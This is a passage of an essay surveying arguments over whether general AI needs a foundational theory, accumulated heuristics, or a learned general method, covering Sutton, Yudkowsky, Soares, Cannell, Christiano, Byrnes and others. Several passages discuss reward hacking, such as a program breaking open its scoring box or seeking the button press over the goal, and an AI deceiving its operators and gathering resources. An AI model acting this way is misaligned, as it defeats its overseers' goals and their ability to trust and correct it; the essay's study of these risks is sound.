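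Choosing which version to build on is also not straightforward. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a version's own test score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so they judge it by the combined results of the version and its descendants. This method, which people found in this case, is a better heuristic for choosing which versions will produce new heuristics.

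Nguyen and colleagues return to Lenat's question of what exactly a program should be searching through. In most systems the language model writes code first and draws lessons from it afterwards. They reverse the order, so that the search runs over general ideas in words and code serves only to test each idea. They also show mathematically what this gains and costs. Let $n$ be the number of sample problems. The average amount by which the chosen heuristic falls short of the best possible one, on new problems, is at most

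$$\sqrt{\frac{I_{\text{code}}}{2n}} \quad \text{for code first}, \qquad \delta + \sqrt{\frac{I_{\text{idea}}}{2n}} \quad \text{for ideas first.}$$

Here $I$ measures how strongly the final choice depended on the particular samples, and so how much of its apparent success may be luck. An idea stated in a sentence or two can fit fewer accidents of the samples than a page of code can, so $I_{\text{idea}}$ will tend to be smaller. The drawback is $\delta$, the most that one can lose by replacing a carefully tuned program with the standard program for the same idea. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 samples, losses range from 0 to 1, and $I$ is 50 for code and 8 for ideas. The limits are then 0.5 for code and $\delta$ + 0.2 for ideas, so searching over ideas first has the better guarantee if $\delta$ is below 0.3. These are worst-case limits that assume a perfect search of the samples.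 In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, searching over ideas often did better than searching over code, and doing both did better still.

In all of these systems people supplied the problem and the scoring function, and this is the largest gap between them and a general intelligence. Tour length, the number of multiplications and the number of passed tests are easy to measure, but it is much harder to write a function that scores a foreign policy or a new concept in biology. Lenat saw this limitation in 1983, when he wrote that a discovery program needs some way to carry out or simulate experiments and cannot get beyond what the simulator contains. A program with a simulator of Newton's physics may find Newton's laws, but it won't find Einstein's.

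Humans manage with very crude scores, such as pain, hunger and the approval of other people, and learn what else to value. Supporters of the heuristic view can reasonably hope that machines will also learn to judge proposals as well as generate them. Eurisko already had heuristics for judging what was interesting. But a learned judge is another heuristic with a limited range, and selecting proposals by its scores will favor those it wrongly rates highly.

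### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped for a while. Then computers became cheaper, and methods that relied on large amounts of search or learning, and much less on human knowledge, overtook the hand-built ones.

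CYC's million handwritten statements are exactly the kind of investment that Sutton warns against. Hanson had argued that if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would want to import CYC's knowledge, since no other source came near it in size, scope and integration. Instead, language models learned from enormous quantities of ordinary, unorganized text. Hanson looks right about the importance of content but wrong about where it would come from. Yudkowsky was right that CYC was not the way to get it. However, his objection that a system cannot learn about the world from the relations between words looks weaker than it did in 2008, because those relations are most of what the early language models had to learn from.

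The essay is encouraging for learned heuristics. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them, a view close to Minsky's. He concludes that people should build in only the general methods that can discover this complexity for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Tooby's claim that no master algorithm exists, unless one separates the method of learning from what it produces. Gradient descent is a few lines of mathematics and works on speech, chess and proteins, but what a network learns through it may still be thousands of special-purpose tricks.

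The essay also counts somewhat against solving the foundations first, since a theory of ideal reasoning is one more piece of human understanding to build in. But Sutton's examples are all contests in which anyone can see who won the game or which program misrecognized fewer words. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory for cases where nobody can measure performance until it is too late, and we can learn little about those cases from the history of computer chess.

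## The case for solving the foundations first

Hanson sees the history of innovation as a long run of small improvements. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks AI researchers kept trying to get around a gap in their understanding and kept failing until somebody filled it. He made this argument as a parable in *Artificial Addition* (2007).

### A world that cannot add

The people in the parable evolved the ability to add, as we evolved the ability to see, but don't know how they do it. Their calculators contain lists of sums that experts typed in by hand. The lists only cover numbers up to one hundred, so anyone who enters 200 + 200 gets an error message. The field has produced many narrow machines, such as ones that only add numbers between twenty and thirty. Its leading experts think it will take at least a century to build a machine that can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

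A list of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 100 has 10,201 entries. A list for all pairs of numbers that fit into 32 binary digits would need about 18 billion billion. A real chip can instead use a rule for one column, which takes in two digits and a carry and gives out one digit and a carry. The rule has eight cases, and the chip applies it 32 times. As Yudkowsky points out, a chip can add large numbers because it treats them as ordered structures of digits. In the imagined calculators, "thirty-seven" is a label with no internal structure.

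Nobody in the parable goes looking for the rule. They make proposals like these, each a version of something people have said about AI:

- Store more sums, until the machine has all the ones that everybody knows. (This is more or less the plan behind CYC.)
- Build a machine that learns how numbers are related by watching sets of apples, as children do.
- Build one that understands ordinary language, so that it can pick up sums from the Web.
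- Evolve an adding machine, since evolution produced the human one.
- Wait for a computer as powerful as the brain, which one speaker expects on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning.
- Train a neural network to add, without its makers ever understanding how it does so.

Yudkowsky draws two morals. First, it is dangerous to hold beliefs that you could not have worked out for yourself. The calculators play back answers that came from a person, much as a student might repeat that light is waves without being able to say why anyone thinks so. Second, people will do almost anything to avoid facing a basic confusion. Calling addition "emergent" or "unknowable" lets them avoid admitting that they lack an idea somebody could find. Finding it might take years of study with nothing to show for it, and Yudkowsky thinks neither universities nor investors will pay for that.

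### The burglar and the earthquake

His real-life example of such an idea comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed graphical models for reasoning under uncertainty. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar. If the owner then learns of a small earthquake near the house, a burglar seems unlikely again. Ordinary logic cannot express this, because a new fact never cancels a conclusion that followed from the old ones. Researchers invented dozens of "non-monotonic" logics that allowed cancellations, but had to keep patching them to get the obvious answers.

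Pearl's method needs a diagram and a few probabilities. One arrow runs from "burglar" to "alarm" and another from "earthquake" to "alarm". To take invented numbers, let a burglar come on one night in 1,000 and an earthquake, independently, on one in 10,000. Either always sets off the alarm, and nothing else does. Then

$$P(\text{burglar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001}{1 - 0.999 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.91, \qquad P(\text{burglar} \mid \text{alarm, earthquake}) = 0.001.$$

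The alarm raises the probability of a burglar from 0.1% to 91%, and news of the earthquake brings it all the way back down, because the earthquake already accounts for the noise. This cancellation follows from the diagram, so nobody had to write a rule about earthquakes and burglars. The same would happen with a wet lawn that either rain or a sprinkler could explain.

This is a good example of a missing insight. How much it helped AI in practice is less clear, as became apparent when Soares later argued with one of his critics.

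### What Yudkowsky predicted

Yudkowsky's boldest claim in *Artificial Addition* is "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." He compares the builders to people shooting arrows blindfolded at a distant target. Nobody can prove that the next shot will miss, but the target is tiny and the arrow could land in very many other places. Taken at face value, the claim means that all the proposals on the list will fail.

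A year later he was more careful. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) goes through five ways of building AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Buy a supercomputer that performs as many operations per second as the brain, and run the best available neural network on it.
2. Wait for the Internet to become complex enough to think.
3. Enter a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Copy a human brain, part by part.
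5. Evolve an AI.

Yudkowsky says that copying a brain and evolving an AI will eventually work, given enough time and resources, although evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. He doesn't say this about the other three. He also says that someone who succeeded without understanding intelligence would have no reason to expect the result to be good, and that for all they knew, it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

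By 2008 he thought that AGI could be built without understanding it, but that this was very unlikely to be practical and would be unsafe. The success of neural networks since then is strong evidence against his view on practicality, but much weaker evidence against his view on safety.

He supports the practical claim with the example of flight. He says it is hard to build a flying machine if you know only that birds somehow fly, and that you need the concept of lift. Jacob Cannell, an advocate of brain-like AI, later observed that the Wright brothers copied birds' wings and the way birds twist them to steer. But the Wrights also built a wind tunnel to measure lift, so the example partly supports both sides.

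Hanson responded to the 2008 essay by saying that people who count on insights to produce AI should ask how often insights come and how many it would take. Yudkowsky answered that this confuses whether compact insights exist with whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time.

Yudkowsky still thinks there is some regularity behind intelligence for science to discover. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Soares point out that bees can build hives but not dams, whereas the brains that once chipped handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors. They argue that such a regularity must exist because humans did not first have to evolve a special brain region for reactors.

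This is a strong argument against the idea that a mind is only a collection of tricks fixed at birth. It is weaker against Sutton, who expects a simple learning method to fill a mind with complicated contents. Scientists might then understand the method perfectly and still not know what a particular mind will do. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something like this in ChatGPT. They say the machinery behind a single habit of such a model might be spread across a thousand different places, so there may be no short and complete description of how it works. But they deny that intelligence has to be like that.

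### A computer the size of Jupiter

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares tests understanding by asking which problems would remain unsolved even if they were made much easier, for instance by unlimited computing power. For example, what program should someone write if they have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the Internet and some robotic factories, and want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible?

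We know how the Jupiter computer could learn some tasks. Suppose an indestructible box displays a picture with questions about it and scores the replies. The computer could run a cut-down version of AIXI, with the score as its reward, and would become extremely good at vision. The same approach would work with a box that held conversations. The box has to be indestructible because the program is designed only to maximize its score, and breaking the box open might be the easiest way to do that.

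Diamonds don't come with a score. The program would have to do three things:

1. Build a model of the world from what its sensors report.
2. Predict what the world would be like after each possible plan.
3. Look inside each prediction and count the diamond, meaning carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms.

The third step is the obvious problem. AIXI's hypotheses are opaque programs, so one can run them but can't search them for carbon atoms. A programmer could insist on models with a slot for "carbon atom", but the machine might then discover that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and later that these are ripples in quantum fields. Its best model would no longer have anything in the slot. People cope with this easily. We start with everyday things, such as rocks and other people, and add deeper levels as we learn about them. A jeweller who studies physics still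 cares about diamonds. Nobody knows how to write this down as an algorithm, even one that would need an impractical amount of computing power.

Soares's example shows that we could not yet use unlimited computing power to build a machine whose goal is to make diamonds. He concludes that we could not yet build an AGI by brute force, which I think most readers would take to mean that unlimited computing power would not be enough to get a generally intelligent machine. The example does not support that broader claim. Soares himself says that we roughly know how to solve any reinforcement learning problem by brute force, and Yudkowsky had already granted that enough simulated evolution would work, so the owner of the Jupiter computer could probably get something very intelligent. They could press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamonds, but its goal would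 then be to get the button pressed.

One reader thought the puzzle came from taking AIXI too seriously. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it can look for the one true model of the world. A machine with limited resources will always have several rough models and switch between them, using the detailed ones only when the extra precision is worth the time. It then has to link "carbon atom" in a rough model to the right arrangement of particles in a detailed one. The reader expected ordinary AI research to solve this, since any AGI would need it. The prediction looks right about ability, because language models move easily between descriptions of diamonds, atoms and electrons. But that doesn't mean anyone can find the link inside a model and attach a goal to it.

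Cannell's more general complaint was that imagining unlimited computing power can mislead people. To simulate an infinite universe, for example, a programmer should compute only the parts somebody is looking at, as some video games do. A faster computer doesn't help the programmer find that trick and may distract from it. Soares said that spare computing power can't make a problem harder, because one can always leave it unused. That is true of the machine, but Cannell meant that imagining the extra power can make it harder for a person to think of the right program.

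### From Poe to Deep Blue

Soares uses the history of computer chess to explain why it is worth working out a solution that nobody can run. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. He said that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, but no move in chess necessarily follows from any other. The Turk was a hoax, since there was a man inside, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine couldn't play chess.

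In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how a computer could in principle play perfect chess. The idea is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards. Give a position the value 1 if the player to move can force a win, 0 if the best they can get is a draw, and −1 if they lose against perfect play. Then

$$V(\text{position}) = \max_{\text{moves}} \left[ -V(\text{position after the move}) \right].$$

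The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. If a player's three moves lead to positions worth 1, 0 and 1 to the opponent, the player should choose the second, which leads to a draw.

No computer could finish this calculation for chess. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion nearly half a century later, looked only part of the way ahead and estimated the rest by rules of thumb. But Soares argues that someone who knew only what Poe knew, and had no concept of a game tree, would not have been ready to start writing a practical chess program.

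He has other examples. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what computers could do before there were any to speak of, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability a rigorous foundation after centuries of paradoxes. The founders of Google DeepMind counted Shane Legg's thesis, which builds on AIXI, among four signs that the time had come to start working on AGI. These cases are impressive, but they are all successes. To know how often this sort of work proves useful, we would also need to count the theories that nobody found a use for.

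Soares concedes that neural network research could have gone far without probability theory, which limits what the chess example can prove. Deep Blue seems to have needed game trees to exist at all, whereas on Soares's account researchers needed probability theory mainly to know when a network would fail. Without it, they could not have proved limits on errors, or noticed that a system had given some possibility a probability of zero and so could never learn that it was true.

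He illustrates the danger with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. One of the winning designs did not use the capacitors that a human engineer would have used. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the design in a simulation would have revealed the problem only if Bird and Layzell had thought to simulate radio waves.

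### Cannell and Soares on approximation

In the comments under *MIRI's Approach*, Cannell questioned whether the missing theory exists. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where everything is an approximation. Graphics programmers have some simple principles, such as dividing space into boxes within boxes so that the computer can treat distant things roughly, but a complete system consists of a great many special cases, each suited to a certain kind of pattern. Programmers judge a new technique by trying it. Nobody tries to prove that it beats the old ones, because there are too many trade-offs between quality and computation. Cannell expected intelligence to be like this, and thought that safety would also have to be worked out by experiment, with researchers testing large numbers of childlike AGIs and breeding from the safest.

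Soares replied that people could have said the same about the expert systems of the 1970s, which used many improvised rules to draw conclusions from hand-built databases. Their builders could have claimed that no clean theory was possible because the world is uncertain and full of special cases. They would have been wrong, because Pearl and others then found one, which made a whole class of improvised solutions obsolete. Soares thought that AI still lacked several tools of that importance.

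He then imagined asking a programmer from the future, who knows how to build an AGI, how the AGI models the world on many levels. He strongly expected a proper explanation, in which the programmer would set up the system, feed it data and walk him through its discovery of general relativity. He wasn't sure what Cannell expected, but one possibility he mentioned was that the programmer wouldn't know either and would say it was just a big neural net that had trained for a long time.

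Cannell replied that, as he remembered it, graphical models soon replaced or supplemented expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Complicated improvised systems went on dominating robotics, computer vision, speech recognition, game-playing and fighter jets for decades, until neural networks began to replace them in most places. A trained network is more complicated than the expert system it replaces, but the complexity comes from training, so programmers have much less to write and maintain. Cannell also argued that complexity should be expected, because any simple model has endless possible approximations, and those that save the most computation tend to have the most special cases.

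If Cannell's history is right, it greatly weakens Soares's example. Graphical models were the correct answer to the burglar puzzle, yet most of the field worked without them until a much less transparent approach appeared. But Cannell also named Bayesian inference as one of the foundations of deep learning, so the field he described did have theory.

Cannell imagined a programmer from the future who used various brain-like networks, knew in some detail what the circuits were doing, and could point to a goal as it changed. So far, the answer that neither man favoured has turned out to be closest to the truth. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the field advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs, without understanding intelligence much better than before.

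### Which claims are about capability, and which about alignment?

Soares's critics did not all agree that neural networks lacked a theory. Another commenter, Eli Sennesh, said that the leading researchers knew very well what they were doing, and pointed to a body of results on "probably approximately correct" learning. A guarantee of this kind says that, with high probability, a system will make mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases. In the simplest version, a learner picks a rule from a list of $N$ candidates, at least one of which is perfect, and chooses one that fits all its examples. To be wrong at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, except with probability $\delta$, it is enough to have

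$$n \geq \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. With a million candidates, and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 1%, that comes to 1,843.

However, the new cases have to come from the same source as the examples. If a learner has seen only dry roads, two rules can agree on all of them but do completely different things on ice, and the learner can't tell from the data which is better. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, regards this as a fundamental obstacle. MIRI has a similar worry, and this problem is a useful place to start on its long disagreement with Christiano.

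The two sides disagree about whether safety researchers should try to align messy AGI or develop principled AGI. Aligning a system means getting it to pursue what people value, and no other aims that would much affect humanity's long-term future. Both sides thought a very intelligent machine could have a silly goal, such as making paperclips, and would by default try to gain resources and deceive its operators. Both doubted that people could fix this by patching one failure at a time.

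Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues were also fairly close to Christiano on capability. They thought a brute-force search might well find agents that learned simple rules of reasoning on small tasks and could apply them to large ones. Human science is a precedent, since it makes predictions about galaxies nobody can visit. This concedes a lot to the view that AGI doesn't need foundations. Christiano thought it quite likely that the details of good reasoning are as untidy as biology, and he took the success of deep learning as evidence that machines do best when they learn those details for themselves.

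The MIRI group's case for theory was mainly about alignment. Shannon's method for chess idealizes what a player does when thinking ahead, so when a program follows it, we can explain its moves with reasons a person could have had. The MIRI researchers wanted the same for intelligence in general. Without it, they thought, people would need some other reason to believe that an AI was aligned, and they found it hard to imagine a convincing one.

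Some of the group's claims fall in between. A network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true may get very good at this, but the puzzle of logical uncertainty is then inside the network, and its makers understand it no better. This objection is about understanding, but the group added that real understanding could lead to much better algorithms. That second claim is about capability and has much less evidence behind it.

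Christiano mainly worried that the principled approach would fall behind other AI research. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and can't expect to invent better AI than everyone else, so he wanted to take whatever technique works and find a way to direct it towards human values, or else find out exactly why that is impossible. He also doubted that safety researchers needed to solve the foundational problems. An AI that helps people with their immediate aims may not need a finished theory of decisions, since those people don't have one either. The MIRI side found "immediate aims" vague and suspected that the foundational problems would return as soon as anybody tried to define the term. Christiano was right that the powerful systems would be messy. Whether people can align them remains open, and neither side thought good performance would settle the question.

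### How the parable has aged

*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), an essay by an admirer of the parable, admits that it "aged not so well". Three of the proposals the parable mocks, taken together, describe fairly well how people build a large language model: collecting enough facts, learning the relations between them, and getting the knowledge by reading the Web.

The essay argues that arithmetic was the wrong stand-in for intelligence. Learning to read is a very roundabout way of learning to add, because language is much more complicated than addition. Going from language to intelligence is much less roundabout, because language is part of intelligence, as is the ability to find a rule behind a set of examples. The parable would have worked if intelligence had a core, simpler than language, that produced all the other abilities. In that case, one might have expected people to find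 the core before they could build a machine that handles language. They built the machine first, which the essay treats as evidence, though not proof, that intelligence is more of a bundle of abilities.

I put less weight on the order of events. If the people in the parable had had the Web and enough fast chips, they might have trained a language model that could add before anyone thought of carrying the one. The rule for carrying would still have been just as simple. So the success of language models is only modest evidence against a simple core of intelligence, but much stronger evidence that people can build something impressive without first finding such a core.

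Later readers of *Artificial Addition* have been divided. One commenter gives Yudkowsky partial credit because the simplest networks did not scale well, and researchers had to find better structures, learning something about vision in the process. But the commenter thinks he was wrong about games and language, where the method that worked was making a general design enormous. Another comment credits Hans Moravec and Shane Legg with better forecasts. In 1988 Moravec, a roboticist, predicted that computers would reach human-level power by 2030 and that AI would depend on it. His view is close to that of the essay's speaker who gives a date in April 2031.

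Yudkowsky has accepted part of this. In episode *#368* of Lex Fridman's podcast (2023), he said that he had not expected stacking more layers of transformers, the networks behind modern language models, to lead all the way to AGI. GPT-4 had already gone further than he had thought the approach could. When Fridman asked whether that intuition had been wrong, Yudkowsky said yes.

Defenders of the parable say Yudkowsky was warning against research that leaves people as confused as before, not making a claim about what people could build. They argue that natural selection had already produced general intelligence without understanding anything, so another success without understanding changes little, and a network that can add still doesn't explain addition. This reading fits his second moral well, as well as what he wrote in 2008 about copying brains and evolving minds. It fits less well with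 "Until you know your idea will work, it won't" and his remark that the clever ideas somehow never work, which are both about results. The defence also assumes that a network nobody understands will stay that way, but researchers have since analysed some of these networks to see how they add.

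## The case that search will find a general method nobody has written down

A third group of researchers expects general intelligence to depend on a compact method that a search could find without a theory, as evolution presumably did. Similarly, a neural network could learn the short general rule for addition before any person had worked it out.

They disagree about whether the method is built in or learned. Jacob Cannell, who argued with Soares about approximation, thinks it is the brain's learning algorithm, which is present from birth. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees about the brain but thinks nobody has discovered its algorithm yet. Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI safety, thinks a system learns the method, and does so late.

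### Too many cases to store

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, argues that such a method must exist. He describes a man whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, dealing with neighbours' complaints about a party, shipping books abroad by Christmas and choosing people for trial hires from hundreds of applicants. Wentworth thinks people can't do such varied work using only a giant pile of special-purpose heuristics picked up by trying things and copying others, though that is a common explanation. He argues that the world varies in too many ways, and people learn too quickly, for that to be enough.

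Suppose a situation has 30 features that can each be present or absent. There are about a billion combinations, and someone who met a new one every second would need 34 years to see them all. With ten more features, it would take about 35,000 years.

This rules out storing an answer for every case, which few supporters of heuristics propose. A heuristic ignores most features, so "keep away from edges" covers a vast number of situations. But someone still has to find the heuristic. If the right rule depends on only 5 of the 30 features, there are 142,506 possible sets of five, yet people often find a workable rule after a handful of tries. Wentworth's argument shows that something must narrow down the candidates before experience does, although that could still be a collection of inherited hints.

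Wentworth adds that researchers already know some general ways of generating heuristics. A standard one in computer science is to drop a constraint and solve the easier problem that remains. For example, a route-finder can ignore the roads and calculate the straight-line distance to the destination. This is quick to compute and never longer than the real route, so the program can use it to postpone unpromising turnings and still be sure of finding the shortest way. The same method works on a sliding-tile puzzle if the program assumes that tiles can pass through each other. Eurisko derived many of its heuristics from records of what had worked, whereas this method needs only a description of the problem. Wentworth doesn't think the known methods are the whole of general intelligence.

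If he is right, a general system should do passably the first time it tries an unfamiliar kind of task, while a collection of heuristics should do well only on tasks similar to those that produced it.

### One learning algorithm for many skills

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) argues that evolution supplied only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout, and a small stock of simple circuits. On this view, the brain learns everything else, including most of how to see. Tooby and his colleague Leda Cosmides hold the opposing view, that the brain's specialised programs are largely innate.

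His main evidence comes from brains with unusual inputs. In an experiment published in 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people navigate by clicking and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in "visual" cortex. Both results would be hard to explain if each region came with a fixed program for one job.

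The size of the genome also limits what evolution can build in. A small worm with 302 neurons has about 90,000 possible connections, and its genome has ample room to list them all. Listing the connections of the human cortex would take something like $10^{15}$ bits, but the human genome holds only a few billion, so it must contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of connections. But short rules can build in useful behaviour, and the young of many mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born.

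Cannell also suggests that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that all vertebrates have, could be the selection mechanism that Tooby's bundle of programs needs. In his simplified model, they learn from reward which brain regions should pass signals to which others. With 100 regions there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible connections, each with its own switch. The selection mechanism in this model is general because it learns, and it can combine the same regions into different mental programs for reading, counting or comparing sounds.

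A critic of the essay noted that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one can cause a lasting loss of a specific ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell replied that both theories predict this, since damaging a computer also destroys the software it has acquired. The critic's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that artificial networks needed far more examples than people do. This suggests that people start with stronger built-in expectations than Cannell allows.

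Vertebrates have shared a basic brain plan for some 500 million years, so a universal learner can't by itself explain why humans do physics and fish don't. Cannell attributes the difference to learned content, and he estimates that 99.999% of the adult mind comes from culture. Like Hanson, he expects future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to their knowledge and computing power.

This brings him close to the heuristic view of what fills a mind. Unlike its proponents, he expects the learner itself to have a short description, and he expects a single learner to cope with senses and subjects that none of its ancestors met. Gradient descent works on a wide range of subjects, which supports both expectations.

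### A planner that pays only late

Ruthenis's version, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), treats generality as all or nothing. A computer needs only a few simple abilities to run any possible program, given enough memory, but one that falls just short of them can't. Ruthenis thinks minds have a similar threshold, and that only minds above it can form a concept of any kind and immediately plan with it.

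Ruthenis gives the example of a person who has forgotten everything about tic-tac-toe, is told the rules, and has an hour to prepare for a few games against a machine that moves at random. The person doesn't need to begin with random practice games. The rules alone give a reason to take the centre, since four of the eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three through each corner and two through each of the other squares. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a "heuristics generator", which produces guidelines like this without much trial and error.

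Such a planner should appear late in training, for these reasons:

1. A planner that can work with any concept is expensive to run.
2. In a simple environment, a few specialised rules do the job as well and more cheaply, so training has no pressure towards anything more general.
3. A system with a rich world model keeps forming new concepts. Finding a separate rule for each one by trial and error becomes hopeless, and the planner starts to pay for itself.
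4. New concepts are also of little use to a system that can't plan with them, so the planner and the rich world model are worth much more together than apart.

This would explain why the small neural networks of the 1990s did not find general intelligence, even if the method is fairly simple. It also predicts a jump in ability, which Ruthenis compares to "grokking", where a network builds up some machinery during training and then rather suddenly becomes much better at a task. Accumulating heuristics alone gives no reason to expect one such jump across every subject at once.

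The jump could be hard to see, however. Ruthenis allows that a new planner might get little computing power and that older heuristics might usually override it. Humans, for example, lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. Slow progress could therefore mean either that a system has not reached the threshold or that it has crossed it but does not yet use the planner much, which makes the theory difficult to refute from a system's behavior alone.

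Ruthenis was fairly sure that the language models of 2023 were below the threshold. Told that "vulpnftj" was −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj, a model could answer 2, but Ruthenis thought this required only a ready-made slot for a variable's name and another for its value, and that a large enough tree of such slots could pass for understanding. Ruthenis also noted that the models' ideas felt stale and had led to no scientific breakthroughs. That evidence is weaker now that AlphaEvolve, which relies on a language model for its suggestions, has found a new way to multiply grids of numbers. Either AI systems crossed the threshold without an obvious jump, or systems below it can do more than Ruthenis expected.

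One commenter suggested that the threshold for generality might exist but be very low. Some extremely simple machines can run any program, and nearly all progress in computing came after people had built machines that could do this. Neural networks may already have been general in this minimal sense by 1995, lacking only size and content. The commenter also noted that logic, strategic games and language had each seemed to need a general core until somebody built a machine that could handle them without one.

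Ruthenis answered that a world without true generality would be more baffling. People would see octopuses do things that worked and never understand why, but in practice they can always work out what an animal is up to. This is weak evidence, because people might not recognise a pattern they couldn't understand.

### What Byrnes thinks language models lack

Byrnes shares Cannell's picture of the cortex. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* compares it to a neural network with random initial weights. The design makes some patterns easier to learn, but the network is useless until it has learned them. According to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, evolution specified the rewards separately, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so that pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

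The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers, and dozens of theories disagree about what the layers do. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could do what the cortex does, including science. Nobody has written such a program, so he concludes that an important learning algorithm is still missing. Although evolution found the algorithm blindly, he thinks people will probably have to program it, after discovering it by studying the brain or by reinventing the same tricks. He doesn't expect an automatic search to find it, because searching through whole learning algorithms takes an enormous amount of computation. Even ambitious attempts have explored spaces that take only about 100 bits to describe.

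Byrnes's argument that language models lack this algorithm concerns imitation, which is how they learn from human text. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* gives the example of a network that teaches itself the video game Breakout, changing its weights over a million rounds, while a transformer learns to predict its moves. If someone then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play, it may be very good at copying the play it has seen. But to keep improving as the first network did, it would have to reproduce a million rounds of that network's weight changes without changing its own weights. An ideal Solomonoff predictor could do this, because its hypotheses include the first network's whole learning program, but Byrnes sees no reason to think that a transformer could.

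Byrnes proposes a test in which a data centre full of AI "geniuses" is sealed off from the world for the equivalent of a century, then opened. A community of human geniuses would have produced new sciences and schools of philosophy in that time. Byrnes thinks language models with frozen weights would not, even if they could keep very long notes, just as no set of notes can turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert.

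The argument covers only models with frozen weights, and Byrnes says it doesn't rule out language models scaling to superintelligence. Developers can keep training a model on what it finds out, so that gradient descent does the new learning. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the publication Transformer, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks continual learning may be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

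Byrnes believes that language models will never reach general intelligence. In 2025 he wrote that their power came almost entirely from imitation, which naturally limited them to existing human knowledge. AlphaEvolve's new method went beyond that limit. But mathematics is an especially favourable case because a computer can score each attempt, and nobody can score a new philosophy that way.

Byrnes has made the most precise predictions in this group. He guesses that a human-level system could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. Once the new approach does anything impressive, he expects it to need between zero and 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. Both estimates would be far too low if intelligence consisted of many separate tools.

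The history of language models offers some evidence about whether progress comes in large or small steps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from small models, one at a time or in groups, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. The rest must have other sources, such as changes whose advantage grows with scale. This makes a long series of small, independent improvements look less likely, but a few large improvements would still not amount to a single general method.

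### Inherited tools

The main reply to all these arguments comes from research on cultural evolution, the process by which people copy, alter and pass on techniques. On this view, much of what looks like general intelligence in one person consists of tools that other people made. Someone making a budget uses numerals, written records and percentages, and would be much less clever without them.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes this case in *The Secret of Our Success*, partly with stories of stranded explorers. In 1861 members of the Burke and Wills expedition ran out of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers learned that they could eat nardoo, a fern, but did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did. They grew weaker while eating plenty of it, and Burke and Wills died. Their general intelligence did not make up for their failure to use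 the local method of preparation. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets*, arguing that people acquire even some basic mental skills, such as imitation, from their culture.

Culture could explain how human abilities grew enormously over thousands of years while brains stayed much the same. A critic of Ruthenis argued that other animals also remember, plan and experiment, so the simplest explanation for how they differ from humans is that they lack language and culture, not some extra all-or-nothing property. Ruthenis replied that language and culture depend on that property, because an animal that can't plan with unfamiliar concepts gains nothing from hearing about them.

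Wentworth accepts that the right unit might be a whole society, but argues that a society also has far too many possible techniques to find the good ones by trying things at random and copying whatever works. This argument is more convincing for rockets than for recipes. A community can improve a recipe through small accidents over many generations, but engineers got people to the Moon within a few years of the first human spaceflight, and most of the problems they had to solve were new.

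Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to inherit, but created a sign language with its own grammar after new schools brought them together. He contrasts them with language models, which he says could not invent language without examples of it. However, in 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simple artificial agents that had never seen any language, and the agents developed signals they could combine to direct each other to places. The children's language was far richer, so the experiment weakens Byrnes's contrast with machines more than it weakens his point about inheritance.

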